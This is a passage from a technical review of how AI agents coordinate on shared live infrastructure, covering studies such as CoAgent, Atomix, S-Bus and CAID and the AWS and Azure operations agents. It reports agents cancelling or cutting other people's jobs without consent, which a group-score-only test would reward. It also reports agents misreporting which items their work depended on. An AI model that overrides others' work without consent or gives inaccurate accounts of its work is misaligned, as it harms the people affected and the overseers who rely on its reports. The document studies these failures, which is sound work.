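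Messages closed about 40% of the gap between silent teams and the single agent for Opus 5, and a third of it for Sonnet 5. The rest of the gap can't all be due to missing information, because the single agent also had the authority to decide whose jobs came first. Adding an agent whose only task was to direct the others improved results for every team size.

In another setting, patients' agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic. For four of the five models, teams without messages did at least as well as teams with them. All the agents could read and write shared patient notes and see the same calendar, so they could learn what others were doing without messages. This lends some support to the idea of recording unfinished work where an agent will see it anyway.

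A message can also reach an agent too late for it to act on. In a third setting, agents filled a shared food order or booked a trip together, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94–99% of the runs that ended with an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But the request was in that agent's context when it placed the order or booking in only 47–67% of those runs. The final result respected the request in 56–68% of the runs where it was in context, compared with 19–36% of the runs where it wasn't.

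The researchers repeated failed runs with different safeguards. With Opus 5, rerunning them without a new safeguard fixed 45.5%, which shows how much chance was involved. Letting only one designated agent place the order fixed about the same share, 47.4%. A check in the ordering software that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages fixed 73.1%. For Sonnet 5, the same check raised the share from 30.3% to 62.3%. Written rules against ordering too early or overriding others also helped, but teams given these rules still did much worse than a single agent.

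Instructions worked far better in the clinic, where Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, use information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. In most of its failures without these instructions, the agent handling the patient had all the facts but offered a later appointment or some other alternative. Across these experiments, instructions seem to help when an agent has the relevant information but uses it badly. They help much less when the information has changed or is in an unread message, as results from the browser study and the clinic bookings in *EnvOS* also show.

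The shared budget also led some agents to stop other people's work. Agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back others' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did so. These figures depend on another model's judgment of what counted as consent, which the researchers didn't check against human judgments, but the differences between models are large.

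Runs with such interference usually had a higher total value than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent can therefore improve the group's score by canceling another agent's half-finished job, especially if that job was less important than its own. Paliskara and colleagues still call this undesirable because the job's owner never agreed to it, but a test that measures only the group's total result would reward it.

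## Tests of coordination methods for agents sharing live systems

Software can coordinate agents without relying on each one to notice the others. Lyu and colleagues built such a system, CoAgent, and compared it with locks, restarts and no coordination. They tested pairs of agents whose tasks interfere with each other, and some pairs worked on a live Kubernetes cluster.

### The canary case, second by second

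In the canary case, agent A repairs every service that runs a bad software image, while agent B creates a trial copy of one of them, a service called geo. Without coordination, the run went like this:

| Time | Event | What A relies on | What B relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services on the cluster. | Three services have the bad image. | Nothing yet |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image. | Three services have the bad image. | Geo has the bad image. |
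| 6.1 s | B creates the canary with that image. | Three services have the bad image (now false, because the canary is a fourth). | Geo has the bad image. |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services on its list. | The list still lacks the canary. | Geo has the bad image (now false). |

If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had finished first, A's search would have found the canary and repaired it with the others. Either way, the canary would have ended up on the good image, so the actual result matches neither order.

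Some agent software tries to prevent conflicts by telling agents to change separate sets of files, but A and B already changed separate objects. The canary was supposed to have the same image as geo. A changed one of these objects and B created the other, so an agent that checked only its own objects could not have seen that the images differed.

A second check would have helped B only if it came late enough. Just before B created the canary, geo still had the bad image, because A's repair came two seconds later. B needed to learn about the repair after finishing its own main step.

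### What locks and restarts cost

For each of ten workloads, Lyu and colleagues took a task from an existing test set and wrote a second task that would conflict with it. Five of the original tasks involve simulated office software, and five involve incidents on a live cluster. They ran every pair ten times with each method, using the low-cost model DeepSeek v4 flash. A trial passed if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

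The table compares each method with running the agents one at a time. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and the number used largely determines the cost.

| Method | Speed | Tokens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | 13% of trials passed |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control with restarts | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
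| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | Within 5% of serial correctness |

At these speeds, two tasks that take an hour one after the other would take about 40 minutes without coordination, 43 with CoAgent, 58 with locks and 65 with restarts. Even uncoordinated agents don't halve the time, because both tasks are done only when the slower agent finishes.

Locking and optimistic control both produced far more correct results than no coordination, but they lost nearly all the time saved by working in parallel. Agents read widely at the start of a task, so under locking each soon holds read locks on many objects. If two agents each try to change something the other has read, they deadlock, and the software restarts one of them with an empty context. Optimistic control uses no locks, but restarts an agent if another has changed something it read. Because agents read so much, almost any change by one invalidates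 the other's work.

The canary case took 50.2 seconds with one agent at a time and 53.1 seconds with locks. In the run with locks, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and B lost all its work and was suspended for about 21 seconds. With restarts, the case took 63.7 seconds. B had listed the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs counted as a conflict, and B discarded about 32 seconds of work. Only one of the repairs was relevant to B's task, and it affected a single setting of the canary.

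These are harsh versions of the classical methods. An agent might recover much faster if it kept its notes after a failed check and learned which value had changed. None of the five methods compared works that way, so the results don't show how much of CoAgent's advantage this kind of restart would also achieve.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in a simulated shop where some agents tried to cancel an order while others tried to change its delivery address. Its results with GPT-4o-mini show why a lock's scope matters. When agents locked the order separately for each tool call, four agents produced three conflicts per run and eight produced seven, as many as without locks. An agent released its lock after reading the order and took a new one to write, so others could change the order in between.

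An optimistic check prevented those conflicts by rejecting three changes per run with four agents and seven with eight, one fewer than the number of agents in each case. Locks held for the whole workflow also prevented them, but made agents wait even when each worked on a different order. The waits were only about a tenth of a second in a version with simulated planning pauses, but with real model calls they would last at least as long as the inference.

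### Why notices need an order

When two agents conflict, CoAgent lets both continue and notifies the one whose information has changed. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the work that depended on the old value.

If every agent received notices about every other agent's changes, they might never finish. Suppose agent X has to set $x$ to half of $y$, agent Y has to set $y$ to half of $x$, and both values start at 64. If they work at the same time, both write 32. Each then learns that the value it used has dropped to 32 and corrects its own to 16, which triggers another pair of notices, and so on. This is a *livelock*, in which the agents keep working without getting closer to finishing. If they had worked one at a time, they would have finished after two writes.

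CoAgent prevents this by putting the agents in a fixed order before they start. Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. If X comes first, $x$ stays at 32. Y gets one notice, changes $y$ to 16 and finishes, giving the same result as running X and then Y.

The full method has several parts:

1. Each tool declares which objects a call reads and writes. An object can be a file or a service, or something as broad as a whole cluster.
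2. When an agent reads an object, CoAgent includes changes by earlier agents and leaves out changes by later ones. Often it can do this with a saved copy or a recorded result. If neither is possible, it temporarily undoes the later agents' changes on the live system.
3. Writes take effect immediately. If an earlier agent's write arrives late, CoAgent undoes the later agents' writes to that object, applies the late one and then repeats the others. It skips this if a later write would replace the value anyway.
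4. If a write changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice to that agent's context before its next inference.
5. Each tool prepares its own compensation before it changes anything. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves the database's structure and contents.
6. If an action can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment, CoAgent holds it back until all earlier agents have finished.

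Together these rules make every dependency point from an earlier agent to a later one, so the dependencies can't form a cycle and the final result is serializable.

In the canary case, A came before B. A repaired geo 15.7 seconds into this run, and CoAgent sent B a notice with the new image. B read geo again, concluded that only the canary's image was wrong and corrected it with one command. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's repair. The whole case took 32.8 seconds, one second more than without coordination.

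If B had been first in the order, the notice would have gone to A instead, because the new canary falls within the list that A had read. That might have worked less well, because A had already dismissed the canary in its final check of the uncoordinated run and could have dismissed a notice for the same reason.

### How far CoAgent's results go

CoAgent's guarantee assumes that agents judge their notices correctly. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. With so few trials, the true rate of such failures for these workloads could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer of these mistakes. That is plausible, since they used a cheap model. But their workloads had only two agents, and an agent that shares a cluster with twenty others would have many more notices to judge.

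Lyu and colleagues constructed the conflicts by hand because tasks in the original test sets never compete for the same object. The comparison therefore shows how the methods perform once a conflict exists, and the 13% pass rate without coordination doesn't mean that 87% of ordinary parallel work goes wrong.

A more important limit for unfinished operations is that the proof covers only the state after all agents have finished and dealt with their notices. Suppose the replica rebuild from the earlier example also runs through CoAgent, under an agent that comes first in the order, and a second agent picks up the alarm. CoAgent includes earlier agents' changes, finished or not, in what the second agent reads, so that agent finds a stopped database and starts it. When the rebuild makes its next change to the replica, CoAgent should undo the start, and the replica will eventually be correct.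 But by then the replica may already have given customers wrong answers, which compensation can't undo.

Locking would have prevented this. The rebuild would have held a lock on the replica until it was done, and the second agent would have had to wait. That wait is justified for an operation that others must not disturb at all. CoAgent could give the same protection if the company registered the command that starts a database as impossible to undo. CoAgent would then delay the command until the rebuild was complete.

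The temporary undo in step 2 carries a similar risk. It would be harmless on a copied file, but customers may notice if CoAgent briefly reverses a change to a service they are using.

Atomix also holds back actions that can't be undone, and Mohammadi and colleagues tested this part separately. In 500 trials, a workflow failed or became outdated, so its confirmation email should not have gone out. Atomix sent none of these emails, while a system that relied on compensation sent 400. In a matching set of 500 valid cases, Atomix delivered every email. The protection depends on tools being labeled correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool, 300 of 500 unwanted emails went out.

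### Rebuilding the list of what an agent has read

CoAgent needs every tool to declare what it reads. *S-Bus*, published a month earlier, describes a system that infers this from the agents' network traffic. It logs each shared item an agent fetches, along with its version. When the agent submits a change to one item, S-Bus checks whether any other item the agent fetched now has a newer version. If so, it rejects the change, and the agent has to read again.

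In one example, two agents read a shared description of a PostgreSQL database, and a third agent then changes the description to SQLite. Without coordination, the first two would submit a migration script and tests for the wrong database.

To test S-Bus, its developer had four agents design a data pipeline together. Each wrote one part and read the other three. None of the 638 changes accepted with S-Bus's check for outdated versions on relied on an outdated version, compared with 590 of 639 with the check off. The check rejected 14 to 16 changes per run on average, and each run needed about 16 accepted changes, so agents had to submit their work about twice on average.

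Much of that extra work may have been unnecessary. In another experiment with 600 runs, each agent again had its own item to write, and a language model judged the combined result coherent in every run, with or without the check. S-Bus can detect that a version has changed but not whether the change matters. A notice like CoAgent's would have let the agents decide whether it mattered.

When four agents all wrote to the same item, the final text contradicted itself in all 90 runs with the check, compared with 77 of 90 without it. With the check, rejected agents tried again until more of their edits got in, but the edits disagreed with each other and the check didn't settle which should stand. Without it, most edits were lost, and some of the contradictions were lost with them. A language model again judged coherence, and nobody compared its verdicts with a person's.

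An agent can also rely on a shared item without fetching it again. Only 26.1% of agents' references to shared items were to items fetched in the same step, and the rest were to items already in the conversation. S-Bus keeps the earlier fetches in its log, which contained 99.8% of the items agents later said they had used.

Those self-reports were unreliable. In a sample of 400 cases, a judging model found that agents had not used 32% of the items they named. A human annotator put the figure at 49%. *S-Bus* concludes that its real coverage is below 70%, but that doesn't follow. Nearly all the items left after removing the unused ones from the agents' lists are still in the log. Coverage would be much lower only if agents had also used many items they didn't name.

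The finding counts against simply asking agents what their work depends on. If up to half of the items they list are irrelevant, a system that checks every item will reject a lot of good work. Listing too much is still the safer error, because an agent that leaves out an item may act on an outdated value without warning.

### Separate copies of a repository

Coding agents are easier to keep apart because each can work in a separate copy of the code. Geng and Neubig (2026) tested this with CAID in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*. A manager agent divides the work among engineer agents, each with its own worktree. Engineers test their changes before the manager merges them into the shared code. If a merge fails, the engineer whose change caused the conflict must resolve it.

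They compared this with a version in which the engineers shared one folder, and the manager gave them different files and warned them not to interfere with each other. All the scores below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Arrangement | PaperBench | Commit0-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Several agents, one folder | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Several agents, separate worktrees | 63.3% | 59.1% |

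On PaperBench, agents reproduce the code of research papers and another model grades the result, so a score of 63.3% is a grade, not the share of tasks the agents completed. On Commit0-Lite, agents write Python libraries that must pass existing tests.

Giving agents separate worktrees, each in its own folder, worked better on both benchmarks than telling them not to interfere with each other. The difference was larger on PaperBench, where the manager had to work out the program's structure from a paper and could not easily tell which files belonged together.

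The parallel agents produced better work than the single agent, but they were slower and more expensive. On PaperBench they took 15% longer and cost about twice as much. On Commit0-Lite they took more than twice as long and cost about four times as much. Some of the improvement could come from doing more work, although doubling a single agent's step limit hardly helped. Adding engineer agents didn't always help, and on Commit0-Lite eight did worse than four.

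Yang and colleagues take CAID as evidence that optimistic control works well when checking for conflicts at the end takes little effort. That is a fair reading for code, where merging and running tests can reveal many conflicts before anyone uses the result.

A smaller study with newer models, *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026), gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 four coding tasks. In one, agents had to remove an outdated option from Django, a widely used web framework. One agent changed the central definition, and three others then updated the code that used it. Even though the steps ran in this order, one part of the code still relied on an attribute that the first agent had deleted, a dependency the plan did not list. Two of the agents also changed the same test file.

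Running all the steps one at a time caused no errors. The parallel plan took about 40% less time but left broken dependencies. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which added the missing dependencies. The new plan worked with both models and was 1.23 times as fast as serial work. Finding it required the failed attempt, however. Together, the two runs would take about

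$$0.60 + \frac{1}{1.23} \approx 1.41$$

times as long as doing the work serially once. The improved plan would pay off only for work that people repeat.

In two of the other tasks, the planning models misinterpreted the problem, and the result was defective whether or not the agents ran in parallel. In the easiest task, uncoordinated agents repaired their own conflicts and finished up to 2.4 times as fast. Coordination clearly mattered in only one of the four tasks, but with so few tasks and only five runs of each setup, the study can't show how common each outcome is.

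### Why a live cluster can't be copied and merged

An agent that debugs a live cluster has to change the cluster and watch what happens. A company could build a second cluster from the same configuration, but it wouldn't have the same customers, traffic or recent data, so the fault might not appear there. The effects of changes to a running system also can't be merged. If a service has already sent messages or charged customers, combining two configuration files doesn't combine those effects.

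Worktrees have the same limit even in programming. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that they separate the agents' code but not the running programs, which still share network ports, databases and outside services unless someone separates those too. Two agents with separate code can therefore overwrite each other's test data.

Even giving each agent a perfect copy of the cluster would not have prevented the canary error. In B's copy, geo would have had the bad image, and B would have used it for the canary. In A's copy, A would have repaired the three services. The two sets of changes would not have overlapped, so the merge would have combined them into the same wrong result. To catch the error, the merge would need a test that compares the canary's image with geo's. Code repositories often come with such tests, but somebody has to write them for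 a cluster.

Copies are still useful for the part of the infrastructure that exists as text. If a company keeps its cluster's configuration in Git, agents can prepare changes on separate branches and test the combined configuration before anyone applies it. An agent responding to an incident often can't wait for those tests. Mraz and colleagues note that incident response has no equivalent of version control, and that its effects are immediately visible and often irreversible.

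### Changes that bypass the software

CoAgent's proof assumes that every action on the shared system goes through its registered tools. An engineer who logs in to a server doesn't use those tools, and neither does another team's script, so CoAgent doesn't order their actions or send notices about them. Statesman had the same limit on Microsoft's networks, and Mohammadi and colleagues say Atomix has it too. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) therefore treats the limits of what such a system can observe as part of the system's guarantee.

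Incomplete coverage can add new errors. When an earlier agent's change arrives late, CoAgent runs a compensation script that undoes the later agent's change and can erase an edit an engineer has since made by hand. CoAgent then repeats the agents' changes but not the engineer's, because it has no record of that edit. The script could prevent this by checking that the value is still the one the agent wrote.

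Saved copies have a similar weakness. CoAgent may give an earlier agent an older copy of a file to hide a later agent's change. If an engineer has since edited the file directly, the copy will lack that edit, which the agent would have seen if it had read the file itself.

The software can also miss conflicts inside the boundary if a tool declares too little of what it reads or changes. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately made these declarations too narrow, they recorded 66 violations in 200 trials. On Kubernetes, a single command can also lead controllers to make further changes that don't appear in its arguments.

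CoAgent keeps agents within its boundary by making them use registered tools instead of arbitrary shell commands. A second agent, which may read the system but not change it, builds new tools on request. In a test with 71 tasks on live clusters, the second agent built 25 tools. The working agent solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an unrestricted shell, and took 20% less time. The tools probably helped by giving the agent ideas about what to look for, so the result provides little evidence about conflicts. But it does show that a company can take away an agent's shell without making the agent less capable.

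Partial coverage still reduces the risk, because fewer of the changes around an agent are invisible to it. Take the earlier example of six relevant changes an hour and five minutes between reading and acting. Without coordination, the chance that someone makes a change in that time is 39%. If a share $c$ of the changes goes through the software, the chance of a change that it doesn't detect is

$$1 - e^{-(1-c)\,rT},$$

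where $r$ is the rate of changes and $T$ the time between reading and acting. With half of the changes covered, this is about 22%, and with 80% covered it is about 10%. This assumes that covered and uncovered changes are equally likely to matter. During an incident, the engineers working by hand may well be making the changes that matter most.

Some benefits don't require the whole company to use the software. If an agent's workflow fails halfway, the software can discard the emails it has held back, even if nobody else uses it. If all the agents use it, it also prevents conflicts between agents, like the one in the canary case.

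The check has to be in the system that everyone changes if it is to protect work by people and scripts. Mraz and colleagues propose that outside services accept a write only if the values the agent relied on are still current. They also want services to offer tentative writes, which take effect only after a confirmation. An unconfirmed write could expire, but it is unclear how long a service should wait when an agent's legitimate work may take hours. If a database service required such checks for every start command, an engineer's script would have to pass them too, but someone who logged in to the server and started the program directly would still bypass them.

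## What an agent should establish before it acts

In the replica example, the agent checked the server, the disk and the log before it started the database, but still missed the engineer's rebuild. Answering seven further questions could have prevented that. The questions come from sources including concurrency theory, outage reports and the documentation of older automation, and nobody appears to have tested them as a set. Either the agent or the software that carries out its commands can answer them.

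1. *Who owns the target, and who else writes to it?* The agent needs the owner's name to have someone to ask. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, give the example of a service that slows down after a deployment. Their agent looks up recent changes and ownership before it runs any diagnostic queries. Other writers matter too, as Reddit's engineers learned when Puppet restarted their autoscaler.
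2. *Which operations are open on it, and when should they end?* Without an expected end, the agent can't tell a rebuild that is on schedule from one that somebody abandoned. Where the agent looks also makes a difference. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, found that Azure offered its dashboard of outages and maintenance only in the web portal, out of reach of an agent that works on the command line.
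3. *Is the reading still current?* An unseen change becomes more likely with time, so the agent should reread every value its decision depends on just before it acts.
4. *Could the odd state be intended?* Patroni's developers added a pause mode because their software could not infer this. An agent can at least look for traces that a crash would not leave.
5. *Will the target refuse the write if something has changed?* Even a last-second check leaves a gap, which only the component that carries out the write can close. If it can't, the agent has to rely more on the other answers.
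6. *Can the agent undo the change?* AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* (2023) advises planning the way back beforehand. A team without a plan may find its application unstable after a deployment and have to choose between a rollback that disrupts active users and a delay that may hurt them anyway. The agent also has to know what the command really does. Switching an Azure virtual machine from the standard to the cheaper "spot" type looks like editing a setting, but it destroys the machine and creates a new one.
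7. *Do others know that it is about to happen?* Once the agent starts a repair of several steps, its own work is an operation in progress that an engineer or another agent can disrupt. A notice also gives the owner a chance to object.

These questions are worth the effort when a mistake would destroy data or somebody's work. Restarting one of fifty identical web servers requires little checking, and reading a log file requires none.

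### The replica example, with and without a calendar entry

The agent picks up the alarm at 14:18. The engineer has either entered her rebuild in the change calendar or forgotten to.

| Question | Complete records | Missing calendar entry |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and other writers | The database team, and a configuration program that the engineer has switched off | The same |
| Open operations | A rebuild of replica 2, from 14:00 to 14:40 | None on record |
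| Current reading | Still stopped | Still stopped |
| Intended state | Yes, the rebuild explains it | Unclear until the agent looks at the data directory |
| Refusal by the target | No, the start command has no condition | No |
| Undo | No, stopping the database again doesn't repair the copy | No |
| Notice to others | A note on the alarm that the rebuild explains it | A question to the database team |
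| Decision | Wait until 14:40 and look again | Ask, and leave the database stopped |

If the records are complete, the calendar entry is enough for the agent to decide what to do. If replica 2 is still down at 14:50, the agent should ask the engineer instead of starting the database, because the copy may be running late.

Without the entry, the calendar is empty. In the earlier invented example, an empty calendar still left a one-in-ten chance that someone was working when an alarm fired. Another half minute of checking can settle whether someone is. The agent measures the data directory twice and finds 144 GB at 14:19:00 and 148 GB at 14:19:30. A stopped database doesn't write files, so something else must be filling the directory, most likely a copy job.

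This check works only while the copy is running. If the alarm had fired after the engineer stopped the database but before she emptied the directory, the files would have looked normal and their size would not have changed. The agent's only evidence would have been the clean shutdown, which is consistent with a deliberate stop but doesn't show whether anyone is still working, so the agent would have to ask.

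### When to act, wait, ask or take a smaller step

Suppose someone is working on the target with probability $p$, and interrupting them would cost $H$. Asking takes $t$ minutes, and every minute without a needed repair costs $c$. The delay costs something only if nobody is at work and the fault is real, so asking is the cheaper choice if

$$pH > (1-p)\,c\,t.$$

If $p$ = 10%, $H$ = $2,000 and $t$ = 10 minutes, the two sides are equal when the fault costs about $22 a minute. One missing replica out of three probably costs less than that, so the agent should ask. In an outage that costs $500 a minute, asking costs $4,500 on average and prevents an average loss of only $200, so the agent should act. But if the command might destroy the only copy of data worth $1 million, asking is cheaper unless the fault costs more than about $11,000 a minute.

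The numbers are invented, and a real agent would have only rough estimates. The formula also assumes that the right person answers within ten minutes. An agent that asks should therefore set a deadline for the answer and, when the deadline passes, take a fresh reading and decide again.

An agent can often take a smaller step that helps without touching the target it is unsure about. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network fault in a payment service. The standard choice was a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress and affected six other services. The paper's system instead moved connections away from the affected part, and the incident was over in 52 seconds.

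In the replica example, the agent could delay large reports that have not started, which would reduce the load on the two remaining replicas and be easy to reverse. Building a fourth replica would be worse, because it would copy from the same primary that is already supplying the rebuild.

An agent can reasonably act without asking when reliable records show no unfinished operations, a final check confirms the fault, and the target system either rejects writes based on outdated state or lets the agent undo the step. It should wait when a known operation explains the symptom and customers aren't being harmed.

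### Where the safeguard belongs

Some of these questions need interpretation. The best argument for relying on the agent's judgment is that the agent can use evidence nobody planned for, such as a directory that keeps growing. But its judgment is inconsistent, as Claude Opus 5's opposite results on the two *EnvOS* tasks showed.

When the target system enforces a condition, it checks that condition at the moment of the write, whether the write comes from an agent, an engineer or a script. Such a check would have stopped the outdated plan in the DynamoDB outage, however long the Enactor had been waiting. But a system can enforce only the conditions someone has built into it. A database that accepts every start command will accept one during a rebuild, unless the engineer's script can register a hold that the database checks.

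Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that an agent try out its plan in an isolated test account, where mistakes harm nobody, and then write what worked as a program that other software can verify before the program runs on the real system. They had reason to be careful, since their 2025 prototypes completed only a third to two thirds of attempts to update virtual machines. However, a test account doesn't contain other people's unfinished work, so a plan to start a stopped database would succeed there and still ruin a rebuild in progress on the real server.

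Human approval lets an accountable person weigh the customers' interests against a colleague's work, and that person may have heard about the rebuild that morning. But an approver who sees only the command cannot know what else is under way.

For steps that nobody can undo, the first safeguard should be a target system that refuses the step while registered work is unfinished, because this still works when the agent has overlooked something or the approver is in a hurry. The target can't protect work that nobody has registered, so the agent still needs to use judgment. Approval is most useful when the agent has found signs of someone's work and includes them in its request.

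### Risk-constrained remediation

Dai and colleagues treat whether to intervene at all as the main decision. Their system can carry out one of 12 repairs, hand the case to a person, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing. For each possible repair it estimates three risks:

- how widely the effects would spread to other services
- how likely a rollback is to fail
- how much five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome

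The system rejects a repair if any of the three exceeds its limit, however likely the repair is to succeed. For example, restarting a database and clearing a cache might each have a 70% chance of success, but the estimated chance of a successful rollback is 25% for the restart and 98% for the cache.

Dai and colleagues tested this by introducing 1,664 faults into a ticket-booking application with 41 services. The system's repairs failed or made things worse 11.2% of the time, compared with 18.3% for a fixed runbook (a list of standard repairs) and 21.4% for a language model without a risk check. The system also resolved slightly more incidents than the runbook, 78.6% against 76.1%.

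But it handed 36.5% of decisions to a person, while the runbook handed over none. If the 11.2% is a share of all decisions, at least 17.6% of the repairs the system made itself failed, only slightly less than with the runbook. Most of the improvement would then come from acting less often. Still, the system chose well which cases to hand over. Four alternative methods that handed over about the same share had failed-repair rates of 13.8% to 14.8%, compared with 11.4% for the system.

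An operator can set a limit on failed repairs, but the system doesn't reliably keep to it. The rate was 11.2% with a limit of 10%, and 7.8% with a limit of 5%.

The experiment can't show whether the system would leave an engineer's rebuild alone, because it included no alarms caused by deliberate maintenance. Every event was a real fault, and each repair ran in an isolated copy of the application where nobody else was working. Checking for disagreement among the five predictors would probably not help, because a stopped database is a familiar condition and all of them might confidently favor a restart. The low chance of a successful rollback is better protection, since it counts against the restart whatever caused the database to stop.

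The rule for when to ask people could make collisions more likely. To save the attention of on-call engineers, the agent asks less when they are busy. When their load rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of decisions it handed over to them fell from 27.8% to 2.8%. Busy engineers are often changing the infrastructure by hand, so the agent would rarely ask what they are doing at the times it most needs to know.

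### AOI and the survey of operations agents

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns reading the system and changing it to different agents. The Observer plans the work but can't run commands. The Probe runs read-only commands. The Executor makes the changes, and software limits it to commands on an approved list. Before a change, the Executor can have the Probe check the system again.

The second look shortens the time between reading and acting, but it is optional, and in the replica example it would again find a stopped database. In AOI, the Observer could also miss a clue because it sees only output that a fourth agent has compressed, and that agent could drop the one line that mentions maintenance.

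AOI solved 66.3% of 86 benchmark tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 41.9% for the previous best system. Its developers credit separating reading from writing, but AOI also handles memory and long output differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that separation. The score also counts a task as solved even if four attempts failed, whereas an agent that restarts the wrong database on a live system may not get another attempt.

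Bilal and colleagues surveyed 185 sources to find out whether safeguards keep pace with the powers that agents receive. The survey first appeared in May 2026 and covers work up to August. Only 13 of the sources describe a language-model system doing operations work. Eight of those systems are read-only, and the other five can propose or carry out limited changes. The evidence is weakest for agents that can make changes, which could also do the most damage. Bilal and colleagues found no system whose developers had tested the whole sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and rolling it back.

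### The AWS and Azure agents

AWS's operations agent, AWS Ops Agent (launched as DevOps Agent), has been able to change resources since 25 August 2026, but only if a customer switches this on (*What's new*, 2026). The agent proposes the exact operation, the target and the rollback steps, and runs nothing until a person approves. In Takayama's test (*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, 2026), each change needed its own approval, and the agent refused deletions. According to AWS's *Document history* (2026), customers have had instructions since December for running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it and rolling it back.

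The agent reads code changes, deployment history, monitoring data and AWS's activity log, so it can learn about some changes other people make. The activity log would show that someone had stopped a virtual server through AWS, but not that an engineer had logged in to the server and stopped the database program.

AWS also lets engineers tell the agent what it has missed by sending a message to a running investigation, which the agent reads between reasoning steps. In the replica example, one sentence from the engineer would have been enough, but she would have had to know about the investigation. If it began with a ticket in ServiceNow, a widely used ticket system, the agent posts its findings and repair plans there, but she would see them in time only if she were watching that ticket while rebuilding the replica.

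In the mode that requires approval, Microsoft's operations agent, Azure SRE Agent, shows approve and deny buttons only for operations on Azure infrastructure. A company that lets the agent make changes through other tools needs separate safeguards for those tools. Within Azure, the agent can run any command its permissions allow, with some limits. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, it refuses deletions and checks for management locks, which administrators place on resources to block changes or deletion.

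A read-only lock on replica 2's virtual machine would stop anyone, including the agent, from restarting the machine through Azure, while the engineer's copy job kept running inside it. Someone with a login could still start the database program.

The table shows how each of the four handles the seven questions, based on the published descriptions of how they decide on and carry out changes.

| Question | Dai and colleagues | AOI | AWS agent | Azure agent |
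|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and other writers | No | No | Partly, from logs and deployment history | No |
| Open operations and their end | No | No | Partly, from deployment history | Only a lock, if someone has set one |
| Current reading | Can wait for more evidence | Optional second look | Safety check before each action | No |
| Intended state | No | No | No | No |
| Refusal if something has changed | No | No | No | Only if the change includes a lock |
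| Undo | Estimates the chance of success | No | Proposes rollback steps | Refuses deletions |
| Notice to others | Only when it hands over a case | No, logs actions for later audit | Approver and incident ticket | Approver, or a report afterwards |

AWS's feature list doesn't specify what the safety check before each action includes, so the check may cover more than the table shows. None of the descriptions includes a step for asking whether somebody intended the odd state, or for finding out when an open operation should end. They also don't mention making a write depend on the values the agent read. A company could fill part of this gap itself. For example, Azure's locks have a notes field where a rebuild script could record who is working on the server and when they expect to finish.
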